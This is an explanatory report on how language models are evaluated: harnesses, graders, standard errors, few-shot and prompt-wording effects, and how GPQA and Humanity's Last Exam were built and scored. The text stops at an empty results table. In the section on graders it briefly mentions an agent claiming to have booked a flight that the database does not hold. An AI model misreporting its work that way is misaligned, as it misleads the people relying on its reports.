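# Six ways of evaluating language models: human votes, model judges, GPQA and HLE, SWE-bench, few-shot prompting and red-teaming

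## The parts of a language model evaluation

A language model evaluation gives a model tasks, grades its outputs and summarises the grades, usually in one number. Developers use evaluations to choose between versions of a model, companies use them to pick a supplier, and governments use them to look for dangerous abilities. An audit is an examination that supports a decision about releasing, buying or restricting a model.

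People who compare or audit language models mostly use six things: ratings computed from human votes; other language models used as judges; GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), two exams of expert-written questions; SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems; few-shot prompting, which puts solved examples before the question; and red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. These are different kinds of things, though they are often listed together. The differences are easiest to see by separating a single evaluation into its parts.

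### From prompt to score

A language model is a program that takes a text (the prompt) and computes, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. To get an answer, software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end. Because the draw involves chance, a model can get the same question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. The probabilities depend on the whole text so far, so anything in the prompt can change the answer, including its layout and the examples before the question.

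*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), a framework from Stanford University, describes every evaluation run as a scenario, a model with an "adaptation" process, and one or more metrics. This report separates the prompt from the model, and grading the answers from summarizing the grades, which gives five parts: the tasks, the prompting method, the model with its harness, the grader and the summary statistic.

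GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, has all five parts in simple form. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a fixed way of grading them. Here the tasks are the word problems. The evaluator can pose each problem on its own, which is zero-shot prompting, or after several solved ones, which is few-shot prompting. *VHELM* (2024), a version of the Stanford framework for models that also take images, classifies both as adaptation, which it separates from the data and the metric. The harness is the software around the model that sends the prompt, sets limits, supplies any tools and extracts the final number from the reply. The grader compares that number with the answer key, the stored list of correct answers. The summary statistic is accuracy, the share of items the model got right.

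The harness can decide the result of an evaluation. Lambert's 2026 lecture *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation* cites a puzzle environment from the benchmark ARC-AGI-3 on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and 97.1% with a hand-crafted one. This is only one environment with a harness made for it, so it shows how far a harness can move a score but is weak evidence of how far one usually does. In a more ordinary case, the model Kimi K2's tool calls succeeded less than 20% of the time until engineers fixed three bugs in the software serving it. The same model's calls then succeeded 99.9% of the time. Both cases support Lambert's conclusion that a score is a property of the whole system.

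Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* compares code, language models and people as graders. Code is cheap and repeatable, but it fails good answers that come in an unexpected form. A language model used as a grader (a judge) can grade free text, but its verdicts vary between runs and need checking against people's. People are the reference point, but they are slow and expensive. With agents, meaning models that work through many steps with tools, the evaluator also has to choose what to grade, because an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. A grader can also fail a good solution. Claude Opus 4.5 once found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the simulated customer better than the expected solution, and the grader marked it as a failure.

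Even the last step involves a choice. If an agent succeeds on 75% of its attempts at a task and the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in three attempts (pass@3) is about 98%, and its chance of succeeding all three times (pass^3) is about 42%. Pass@3 is useful to a programmer who can throw away bad drafts, but a company putting the agent in front of customers should look at pass^3, because it needs the agent to succeed every time.

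### Where the six methods fit

| Method | Part it supplies | What the evaluator must still choose |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA and HLE | Tasks, with an answer key | Way of asking, harness |
| SWE-bench | Coding tasks, with software tests as grader | Way of asking, harness |
| Human votes | Grader | Tasks, harness, how to turn votes into a rating |
| Model judges | Grader | Tasks, way of asking, the judge's instructions |
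| Few-shot prompting | Way of asking | Everything else |
| Red-teaming | A search for tasks on which the model fails | Grader, what counts as failure |

Most human votes come from an arena, a website where visitors submit tasks, compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The operator fits a numerical rating for each model to the votes, so that the difference between two models' ratings predicts which one wins.

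Some of these methods complement one another. An answer key works for a physics question but not for a request to make a letter sound kinder, which a human voter can judge. An exam score is an average over items chosen in advance, while a red team looks for the worst case. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of government AI institutes, excludes red-teaming for roughly this reason, as a different kind of test from the capability evaluations the guide covers.

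The six methods overlap, so their results aren't independent. A GPQA score obtained with five solved examples in the prompt is a single measurement that uses both a benchmark and few-shot prompting. A red team that collects thousands of replies will probably use a model judge to grade them, so the judge's mistakes will affect its results. Evaluators decide whether to trust the judge by comparing its grades with human grades, which NAAIMES recommends doing on a representative sample. If the human graders prefer confident, well-formatted answers, a judge with the same preference will look accurate, and its agreement with them will be weak evidence that either is right.

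Evaluators adopted these methods at different times, as models changed. The early large models were base models, trained only to continue text, so evaluators put solved examples in the prompt to get usable answers. By convention, they used five examples for MMLU (a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects) and eight for GSM8K. Around 2022, developers began training models to follow instructions and hold conversations. Conversation has no answer key, so part of the evaluation shifted to human votes in Chatbot Arena and model judges in benchmarks such as MT-Bench. Later, models that reason at length before answering scored close to the maximum on the older exams, and test writers turned to experts for harder questions and to real software projects for coding tasks. According to Lambert, zero-shot prompting, which gives no solved examples, was the norm by early 2025. Much testing of the strongest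 models now has agents use tools on tasks that take hours, and progress on such tests has been quick. Anthropic reports that models went from 40% to above 80% in one year on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked subset of SWE-bench.

### Four ways to doubt a score

**Validity** is how far a score measures the ability or behaviour it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that pupils sit without calculators. The questions use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a benchmark that reuses them to test mathematical ability leaves out calculation with large numbers, which language models have struggled with. Bean and 28 other reviewers went through 445 benchmark papers and found that only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was said to measure.

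**Reliability** is how far a repeated measurement gives the same result, whether or not the measurement is valid. Olmo 3's developers ran the same benchmarks three times on each of 14 models. The standard deviation between runs was 1.48 points for GPQA and 0.22 for MMLU. Much of this difference presumably comes from the number of questions, which is a few hundred in GPQA and about 16,000 in MMLU.

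**Contamination** means that test items or their solutions were in the model's training data. The Tülu 3 paper reports that NuminaMath, a popular public training set, contains problems from the MATH benchmark. A model trained on NuminaMath may answer those problems from memory instead of solving them. One check is to rewrite the problems with new numbers and see whether the score falls.

**Saturation** means that scores are so close to a benchmark's ceiling that it no longer separates the best models. BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, was saturated by early 2025, when the top reasoning models had nearly perfect scores (Wolfe, *The Anatomy of an LLM Benchmark*). The ceiling is often below 100% because answer keys contain errors. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) rated 29 of 60 benchmarks as highly or very highly saturated. That count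 depends on a generous allowance for noise. They calculate the error as if a benchmark had only the square root of its real number of items, so a 198-item benchmark can receive one of these ratings even when its top five models, all near 90%, are spread over almost seven points. The order of the benchmarks from most to least saturated barely changes under other allowances. They also found that private test sets saturate like public ones, but their sample had only four private sets.

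### How much of a gap is chance

Suppose a benchmark's items are a random draw from a large pool of similar questions, and the model would get a share p of the whole pool right. Each item scores 1 or 0, with variance p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent items divides the variance by n. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and the pool value, is the square root of the result:

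SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In practice, evaluators use the observed score as an estimate of p, and the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error next to every score. In the review by Bean and colleagues, only 16% of papers used any uncertainty estimate or statistical test to compare results.

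GPQA Diamond, the most strictly filtered part of GPQA, has 198 items. A score of 90% on it has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1/198), or about 2.1 points, and a 95% confidence interval from roughly 86% to 94%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. HLE has 2,500 items, so a score of 90% on it would have a standard error of 0.6 points and an interval from about 89% to 91%.

The formula gives intervals that are too narrow for small benchmarks. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of evaluations with known true accuracies and found that at 100 items the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time. When a model gets every item right or every item wrong, the formula gives a standard error of zero. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, an older formula that still works near 0%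 and 100%. For a score of 20 out of 20, the Wilson interval runs from 84% to 100%. For a score of 90% on 198 items, it differs from the simple interval by less than a percentage point at either end, so the simple formula is adequate there.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For the fixed questions, the only noise is the model's variation between runs, which more runs will reduce. The population estimate also depends on which questions happen to be in the benchmark, and rerunning the model doesn't remove that uncertainty. NIST tested 22 models on GPQA Diamond, among other benchmarks, and found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on its 198 questions but not on the population. A buyer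 whose own questions only resemble those in the benchmark needs the population figure.

#### Comparing two models item by item

Comparing two models' separate intervals discards information if both models answered the same items. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) illustrates this with exams. If one student scores 50% on this year's exam and another scores 60% on last year's, last year's exam may have been easier. If both took the same exam, a difference in difficulty can't explain the gap.

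Invented figures show the size of the effect. Model A gets 178 of 198 items right and model B gets 168, a gap of 5.1 points. If the results are treated as two separate exams, the gap has a standard error of 3.3 points and a 95% interval from −1.5 to 11.6, so it could be chance. The same results can also be compared item by item. Both models got the same 164 items right and the same 16 wrong. They disagreed on only 18, of which A got 14 right and B got 4. The average item-by-item difference has a standard error of 2.1 points and a 95% interval from 0.9 to 9.2, so A's lead no longer looks like chance. An outsider can repeat this analysis only with both models' item-level results, which a leaderboard that prints only totals doesn't supply.

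Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps. For HumanEval, a coding benchmark with 164 items, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by at least 11 points for the gap to be statistically significant with separate analysis, 8 points with paired analysis, and 2 to 4 points with both pairing and averaging.

A benchmark needs more items to detect a true difference reliably than to make an observed difference of the same size statistically significant. Miller calculates that it needs about 1,000 independent items to detect a true 3-point difference 80% of the time. With 198 items, the smallest difference it would detect that often is 13.2 points if each model answers each item once, and 7.5 points if each model answers each item ten times. These figures assume that the items' difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, which overstates the noise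 for models near the maximum score. Still, even in the paired example above, a two-point lead on GPQA Diamond is about one standard error, which is weak grounds for preferring a model.

#### Related items

All of this assumed that items are independent, and in many benchmarks they aren't. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. A model that misreads a passage will tend to miss several of its questions. If models always got a passage's questions all right or all wrong, each passage would count as only one observation. Miller corrects for this by adding a term to the variance for every pair of items in the same group, which is positive when a model tends to get both right or both wrong. The correction raised the standard error on DROP from 0.44 to 1.34 and nearly doubled it on MGSM, which consists of 250 mathematics problems translated into several languages. Coding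 tasks from the same software project are probably related in the same way, so the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, which come from a small number of Python projects, likely provide less information than 500 unrelated tasks would.

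## Few-shot prompting and how wording changes scores

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, use this few-shot prompt, with two solved examples, to sort film reviews into positive and negative:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prompt ends where the third label belongs. The harness compares the probabilities the model gives to "Positive" and "Negative" as the next word and takes the more probable one as the answer. The prompt contains no instruction, but its first two lines make the text likely to continue with one of those two words, and with the one that suits the review. This is called in-context learning. The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) don't change, and the examples affect the output only as part of the text the model continues.

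Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, made few-shot prompting a standard way of testing models. They introduced GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights, and tested it on more than two dozen datasets in three ways: few-shot, with as many examples as fit into the prompt (usually 10 to 100); one-shot, with a single example; and zero-shot, with only an instruction. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, accuracy was 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The usual alternative at the time was fine-tuning, which changes the weights and takes thousands of labelled examples for each task. With few-shot prompting, one unchanged model could be tested on every dataset. Brown and colleagues also thought zero-shot testing was sometimes "unfairly hard", because a request for a table of 200-metre world records, for instance, doesn't specify what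 the table should contain.

### What the examples supply

Brown and colleagues left open whether a model learns a new task from the examples or recognises one from its training. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give a theory in which the model recognises the task. Training documents are coherent over long stretches, so a model has to infer what sort of document it is processing to predict the text well. Solved examples in a prompt also have something in common, and each one gives the model more evidence of what that is.

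*Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) tested six models, each scored in two ways, with 16 examples per prompt on up to 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. When the examples' labels were replaced with random ones, so that "Beautiful film" might be labelled "Negative", scores fell by only 0 to 5 points for nearly all models. Scores fell further, by 3 to 16 points for most models, when the example texts were swapped for sentences from an unrelated source. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points under the usual scoring. The examples seem to have helped mainly by indicating the kind of text, the possible labels and the layout. GPT-J, a six-billion-weight model, was an exception, losing nearly 10 points on classification when every label was wrong. Random labels can't teach a rule that the model doesn't already have, so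 the result probably holds only for familiar tasks such as judging sentiment.

### Order, labels and layout

The order of the examples in a prompt can change a model's accuracy, which suggests that the examples do more than identify the task. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, took four labelled film reviews and tried all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of different sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, the same as guessing. How well an order worked on one model did not predict how well it worked on another. One order scored 88.7% on the largest GPT-2 but 51.6% on the next size down. On some tasks, order mattered less for larger models. On film reviews, the standard deviation of accuracy was 10.7 points for a small GPT-3 and 0.6 for the full one, but the full GPT-3 still had a standard deviation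 of 7.3 points when separating subjective from objective sentences.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar range, 54.3% to 93.4%, for a small GPT-3, and traced much of it to three biases. First, the model too often predicts labels that are frequent in the prompt. Second, it too often predicts labels near the end of the prompt. After three positive reviews and then a negative one, it labelled nearly 90% of new reviews negative, although half were positive. Third, it too often predicts words that are common in ordinary text. When it sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 equally frequent topics, it answered "book" eleven times as often as "artist". The first bias explains why a single example lowered average accuracy on the same dataset from 36.0% to 25.9%, as the model often just repeated that example's label.

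All three biases tilt the model towards some labels whatever the input is, so Zhao and colleagues measure the tilt and divide it out. They call this contextual calibration. The evaluator keeps the examples but replaces the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". If p(y) is the probability of label y for the real input and p₀(y) its probability for the empty one, the corrected probability is

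q(y) = [p(y)/p₀(y)] / Σ [p(y′)/p₀(y′)]

where the sum runs over all the labels and makes the results add up to 1. With the two-example prompt above, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% chance of being positive, which leaves 38.2% for negative. Suppose a real review gets 55% positive and 45% negative. Dividing gives 0.55/0.618 = 0.89 and 0.45/0.382 = 1.18, and rescaling turns these into 43% and 57%. The answer changes from positive to negative. With two labels, the correction simply moves the cut-off from 50% to 61.8%.

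The method raised average accuracy by up to 30 points and made scores more stable across prompts. But it can't remove every effect of example order. When Lu and colleagues applied it to two-example prompts, accuracy rose a lot but still varied widely between prompts. The method also needs label probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't supply.

Prompt layout can change scores even when the examples and their order stay the same. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only separators, spacing, capitals and option numbering on 53 tasks. With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and worst was 7.5 points, and for LLaMA-2-13B the gap reached 76 points. On a task with four answer types, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random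 guessing among four equally frequent types would score 25%, so the model with the lower score had probably settled on a label that was rarely right, which would make this another case of label bias.

More examples don't reliably help either. Newer models accept prompts long enough to hold hundreds of examples, and *AdapShot* (2026) measured the effect of up to 1,024. Qwen2.5-7B scored best on most tasks with 256 to 512 examples, far more than the usual five or eight. But on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76% with 256 examples to 73% with 512. A three-point drop could be chance on a test of a few hundred questions, but it gives no reason to use the longer prompt.

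### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Most of these results come from base models. Evaluators can simply tell a model trained to follow instructions what they want. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2025) compares prompts that contain worked solutions with prompts that only ask for step-by-step reasoning. For recent strong models, the worked solutions no longer improved the reasoning and mainly brought the output into the expected format.

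In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek warns that few-shot prompting its reasoning model R1 "consistently degrades its performance", and recommends describing the problem directly and specifying the output format. One plausible reason is that R1 learned by writing its own long solutions to questions given without examples, and short examples may pull it away from that. But DeepSeek gives no figures with the warning, and it used three examples itself when scoring R1 on the reading test DROP. In *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's accuracy at sorting Amazon reviews into five levels rose from 76.8% zero-shot to 91.3% with 30 examples. The line between a four-star and a five-star review is a convention, which examples can show better than an instruction can. The safest reading is that examples are unlikely to help a reasoning model with a well-posed problem, but may help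 when the labels themselves need explaining.

Wording is a separate issue from examples, because a zero-shot prompt still has to be worded. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered the questions in six multiple-choice benchmarks without changing the right answers. The table shows some of their results, in points lost. Each figure is the largest drop among the changes of that type, averaged over the six benchmarks, so a typical change lowers scores by less.

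| Model | Typos and spacing | Stray characters around the prompt | Added context, such as a persona | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing hardly affected any of these models except GPT-5, which ran with almost no reasoning. Damaged text made all of them perform worse. This weakness matters for people who type carelessly, but it matters less for benchmarks, whose questions normally contain few typos.

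Changing the prompt can have no significant effect on accuracy when reasoning is switched on. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test under three prompts: a bare question, an expert persona with a prescribed method, and an order to reply with one letter. No model's overall accuracy differed significantly between prompts. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, which left little room for any effect, but the two weakest models scored only about 57% and 63%, and their scores also moved by less than two points. On a separate 77-question test, one of these weak models scored 53%, 60% and 70% under the three prompts, an apparently large and statistically significant effect that disappeared on the longer test.

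Small samples make other results hard to interpret too. *PersistBench* (2026), which tests whether models misuse stored memories, reworded 50 of its samples. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failure rate fell from 36% to 34%, while Gemini 3 Pro's rose from 68% to 76%, a difference of four samples. Rewording can still change very small models' scores by more than chance is likely to explain. In *Measuring the Microtask Eligibility Gap* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B scored 0.913 on one task and 0.551 after a neutral rewording.

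In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models on three benchmarks with about 20 rewordings of each problem. On average, the share of problems a model got right under at least one wording was 74.7 percentage points higher than the share it got right under every wording. Phi-4, whose ordinary score on GSM8K was 93.4%, got 99.2% of the problems right under at least one wording and 38.2% under every wording.

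This gap is closer to the difference between pass@k (at least one of k attempts succeeds) and pass^k (all k succeed) than to a range of possible benchmark scores. If a model had a 95.5% chance of being right under any wording, independently each time, it would get all 21 wordings right on only 38% of problems, yet its score under any single wording would stay near 95.5%. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain. That is nearly inevitable, since a model that starts at 93% can gain at most 7 points and can lose 93. The changes between right and wrong answers aren't pure chance, because the models largely agree on which rewordings do the most harm. But language models wrote the rewordings, checked that the answers still held and graded the replies, and nobody compared their decisions with people's. That comparison matters because human checkers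 in *State of What Art?* (2024) rejected 10% of machine-written instructions for one benchmark and about 16% for another.

### Answers the harness misreads

A change of wording can also change the form of the reply, so that the harness marks a right answer wrong. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from such grading errors. They ran seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates and graded the same tasks in two ways. For multiple-choice questions, the traditional method compares the probabilities of the option labels without using a written answer. This works badly when a chat model would have begun its reply with "The correct option is" rather than the option label. The second method used a judge to compare the full reply with the answer key.

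On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI-3, Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% under the traditional method, depending on the template. The standard deviation was 28 points, compared with half a point with the judge. A judge isn't essential, because on the MATH benchmark, rules that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's.

Hua and colleagues also had people mark Gemma-2's answers to 50 questions from GPQA Diamond under all 12 templates. The answer was always right or always wrong on only 52% of the questions. Single answers therefore flipped often, while the overall score, as graded by the judge, hardly moved. This largely reconciles the study with that of Thakur and colleagues, who counted flips. An auditor can mostly ignore the flips when measuring an average, but not when the same question needs to get the same answer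 every time.

Extraction errors still occur in current evaluations. Most harnesses find the final answer with a regular expression, a pattern that matches text such as "the answer is" followed by a letter. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that on GPQA such patterns had a failure rate of 4.9% for Apertus 8B and 21.2% for the larger Apertus 70B, so a harness that marks answers it can't extract as wrong could rank the smaller model first. In *ABCD* (2026), the main pattern caught over 95% of most models' answers but only 70 to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mostly because of formatting such as missing spaces. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a scoring script that treats every full stop as a decimal point and drops the zeros after it, so a German answer of "1.000", meaning one thousand, becomes 1.

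A judge can err in the other direction, by giving credit too freely. *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation* (2026) went back to pattern matching for its multiple-choice questions after human checks showed that its judge did this. The patterns found no answer in 1.5% of 345,600 replies, and in at most 4.2% of any one model's replies. Publishing that rate for each model takes almost no effort and lets readers compare it with the gap between models' scores. Checking a sample by hand also takes little effort. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), a check of 200 replies found that the rules had extracted the answer correctly in 98.5% of them.

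### When a prompt reverses a ranking

Changing the prompt can change how models rank because it affects some models more than others. Sclar and colleagues looked at cases where one model beat another by at least two points in one prompt layout, and measured how often a different layout put the loser ahead by at least two points. For LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B, this happened 14% of the time. In 76% of those reversals, both results were statistically significant, so evaluators using different layouts would have confidently reported opposite conclusions.

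Romanou and colleagues found that a single change to the prompt altered the order of six open models in 63% of cases. That count includes swaps between nearly tied models, so rank correlations are more informative. Splitting words gave zero-shot correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 with the original order, equivalent to about two swaps between neighbouring models. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt gave correlations of 0.63 to 0.67, equivalent to one model moving three places.

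A rough formula gives the chance that a prompt picked at random reverses the order of two models. Let g be the average gap between their scores over many reasonable prompts, and s the standard deviation of that gap from prompt to prompt. If the variation is roughly normal, this chance is Φ(−g/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the judge-graded ARC-Challenge results of Hua and colleagues, Ministral-8B averaged 83.5% and Llama-3.1-8B 82.8%, with standard deviations of about one point each. If prompts affect the two models independently, s is 1.4 points and a single random template puts Llama ahead about 30% of the time. Gemma-2 led Qwen2-7B by 4.4 points with an s of 0.8, so hardly any template would reverse that pair. Under the traditional scoring, Gemma-2 had a standard deviation of 28 points, so the result of almost any comparison with it would have depended heavily on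 the choice of prompt.

Averaging over m independently chosen prompts divides s by √m. With 12 templates, the chance of putting Llama ahead falls from 30% to about 4%. Like repeating runs, averaging over prompts doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 questions, the average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 when a judge graded the answers. Better prompting removes only one of the many reasons that models with close scores on a short test change places.

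Testing with twelve prompts normally costs twelve times as much as testing with one, which is affordable for short questions. Hua and colleagues found that 12 templates gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge as more than 100. Sclar and colleagues searched 320 layouts for GPT-3.5 at under $10 per task by testing each layout on small batches and spending most of the budget on those that looked best or worst. When every benchmark item is a long agent run, even a second prompt may be too expensive. An evaluator who can afford only one pass can draw a template at random for each question. The score then estimates the average over templates but gives little information about how much scores vary between them.

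Reports should give the standard deviation, or at least the number of prompts, along with any range. A range grows as more prompts are tried, so a range from 10 prompts isn't comparable to one from 300. Sclar and colleagues expect the spread to grow by at least five points on about 17% of tasks when the number of layouts goes from 10 to 20.

The evaluator also has to decide whether to give all models the same prompts. A single shared prompt may happen to suit one model, since layouts that help one often don't help another. Giving each model its own best prompt avoids this problem, but the best of many scores is partly luck. The evaluator can limit the effect of luck by choosing the prompts on one set of questions and reporting scores on another. A company that has already fixed the prompt its product will use can compare the models under that prompt alone, as Sclar and colleagues accept.

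## GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam

GPQA and HLE both use expert-written questions with an answer key. GPQA's makers looked for questions that experts could answer and clever non-experts could not, while HLE's makers kept questions that the leading models of late 2024 got wrong. This difference largely explains why HLE has had so much trouble with its answer key.

### GPQA and its Diamond subset

Rein, Hou and colleagues released GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) in 2023. It consists of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, each with four options. The researchers wanted it for work on scalable oversight, the problem of how people can supervise an AI system that knows more than they do. Such work needs questions that experts can answer but intelligent outsiders can't.

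Someone who had a doctorate in the field, or was studying for one, wrote each GPQA question and explained the answer. A second expert in the field tried to answer it and gave feedback, the writer revised it, and a third expert tried the revised version. Then three people with similar training in other fields tried it. They could use anything on the web except language models, and spent over half an hour per question on average.

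"Google-proof" means these outsiders mostly failed. They got 34% right, according to the benchmark-tracking site labindex.pages.dev, when guessing would give 25%. Experts in the field got 65%, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised afterwards. The best set-up with GPT-4, the strongest model at the time, scored 39%. The label describes people searching the web in 2023, so it doesn't guarantee that a model with a search tool will fail to find an answer today.

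Most published GPQA scores are for Diamond, the 198 questions on which both experts matched the answer key and at most one of the three non-experts did. A question with a wrong key easily passes the non-expert test, since few people will reason their way to a wrong answer, but it rarely passes the expert test. Two experts guessing at random would both match the key one time in sixteen, and two who knew the subject would both have to make the same mistake as the question's writer.

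The same selection makes it hard to say how well people do on Diamond. The 65% comes from the wider collection, which includes questions that the experts got wrong. The validators' results on Diamond would be inflated, because a question was included only if they answered it correctly. A fair human baseline needs experts who took no part in the selection. Any claim that a model beats "PhD experts" on Diamond therefore depends on which experts were tested and which questions they answered.

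labindex.pages.dev lists a top score of 94.3%, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that 5 to 10% of the questions are invalid. A score of 94.3% leaves about 11 wrong answers out of 198, and 5 to 10% of 198 is 10 to 20 questions. The best models may therefore be missing hardly anything except the faulty items. Even a perfect chemist, biologist and physicist would match the key on a faulty item only by luck, perhaps one time in four, which puts the practical ceiling at roughly 93 to 96%.

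Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several benchmarks into an "Intelligence Index", dropped GPQA Diamond from the index on 4 September 2026 because the top models had saturated it. In the same update, it doubled the weight of private test sets to 40% to make the index harder to game. GPQA Diamond can still measure a small or cheap model that scores 60%, but it no longer helps buyers choose between the leading models.

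### How the organisers built HLE

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI organised HLE to replace exams that had become too easy for models. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (*Humanity's Last Exam*, 2025) collected its questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees. They offered $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone with an accepted question.

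Before a contributor could submit a question, software tested it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview if the question had no image. A short-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right, to allow for a lucky guess. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, of which about 13,000 passed and went on to human reviewers.

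The reviewers had graduate degrees in their fields, and each question received one to three reviews in the first round. Their main job was to help contributors write precise questions with a single answer. They had an estimated three to five minutes per question, and they did not have to check the answer if solving the problem would take more than five. In a further round, the organisers and the most careful reviewers chose the final questions. They were supposed to mark down questions that were hard only because they needed a calculator or a computer program, since the models under test had neither.

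The first public version of Humanity's Last Exam had about 2,700 questions. The organisers invited the public to report errors and looked for questions that a web search could answer. If a model answered a question correctly with search but not without it, someone inspected the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. The organisers took some replacements from a backup pool and finalised the exam at 2,500 questions in April 2025. A peer-reviewed account appeared in *Nature* in January 2026 as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

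The organisers also kept a private set of questions to detect models that had learned the public ones. A model that scores much higher on the public set than on the private one has probably seen the public questions. Outsiders can't make this comparison, because Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers' leaderboard, gives no scores on the private set.

### Grading answers and confidence

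About 24% of HLE's questions are multiple choice, with at least five options. The rest are "exact-match" questions, which ask for a number, a name, a formula or some other short string. One asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Around 14% of all questions require interpreting an image.

Exact match is a slightly misleading name, because an answer can be correct without being identical to the key, such as 0.5 when the key is 1/2. HLE therefore uses a judge model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to extract the final answer from the reply and decide whether it agrees with the key. The judge is instructed not to solve the problem itself and to accept numbers within a small margin of error. This is much easier than judging an essay, but judges still make errors in borderline cases such as rounding, so Scale Labs asks evaluators to publish which judge model and prompt they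 used.

Models also have to state how confident they are in each answer, from 0 to 100%. A model is well calibrated if it is right on about 70% of the answers in which it claims 70% confidence. To measure the departure from this, the scoring code sorts the answers by confidence, divides them into groups of about 100, and compares average confidence with accuracy in each group. With n_b answers in group b out of N in total, average confidence c_b and accuracy a_b, the calibration error is

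CE = 100 × √( Σ (n_b/N) × (c_b − a_b)² )

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose a model claims 90% confidence on half its answers and gets 60% of those right, and claims 50% on the other half and gets 40% right. The gaps are 0.3 and 0.1, the weighted average of their squares is 0.05, and the calibration error is about 22.

Calibration error should be read together with accuracy, because it can't be smaller than the gap between a model's average confidence and its overall accuracy. GPT-4o scored 2.7% with a calibration error of 89, so its average confidence was at most about 92%. The top entry on the leaderboard has 54.8% accuracy and a calibration error of 39. A model with that accuracy would get the same error if it claimed 94% confidence in every answer. The fall from 89 to 39 could therefore come entirely from more right answers, with no increase in doubt about the wrong ones. The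 next entry, with 46.5% accuracy and an error of 20, can't have averaged more than about 67% confidence, well below that 94%. An auditor who cares about false confidence might prefer it to the top entry.

If a reply contains no confidence figure, the judge records 100% by default. A model that often leaves the figure out will therefore look overconfident when it has only failed to follow the format.

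### Scores from 2025 to 2026

Phan and colleagues reported these results in 2025. The last column shows which models had also served as filters for incoming questions.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error | Filter model |
|---|---|---|---|
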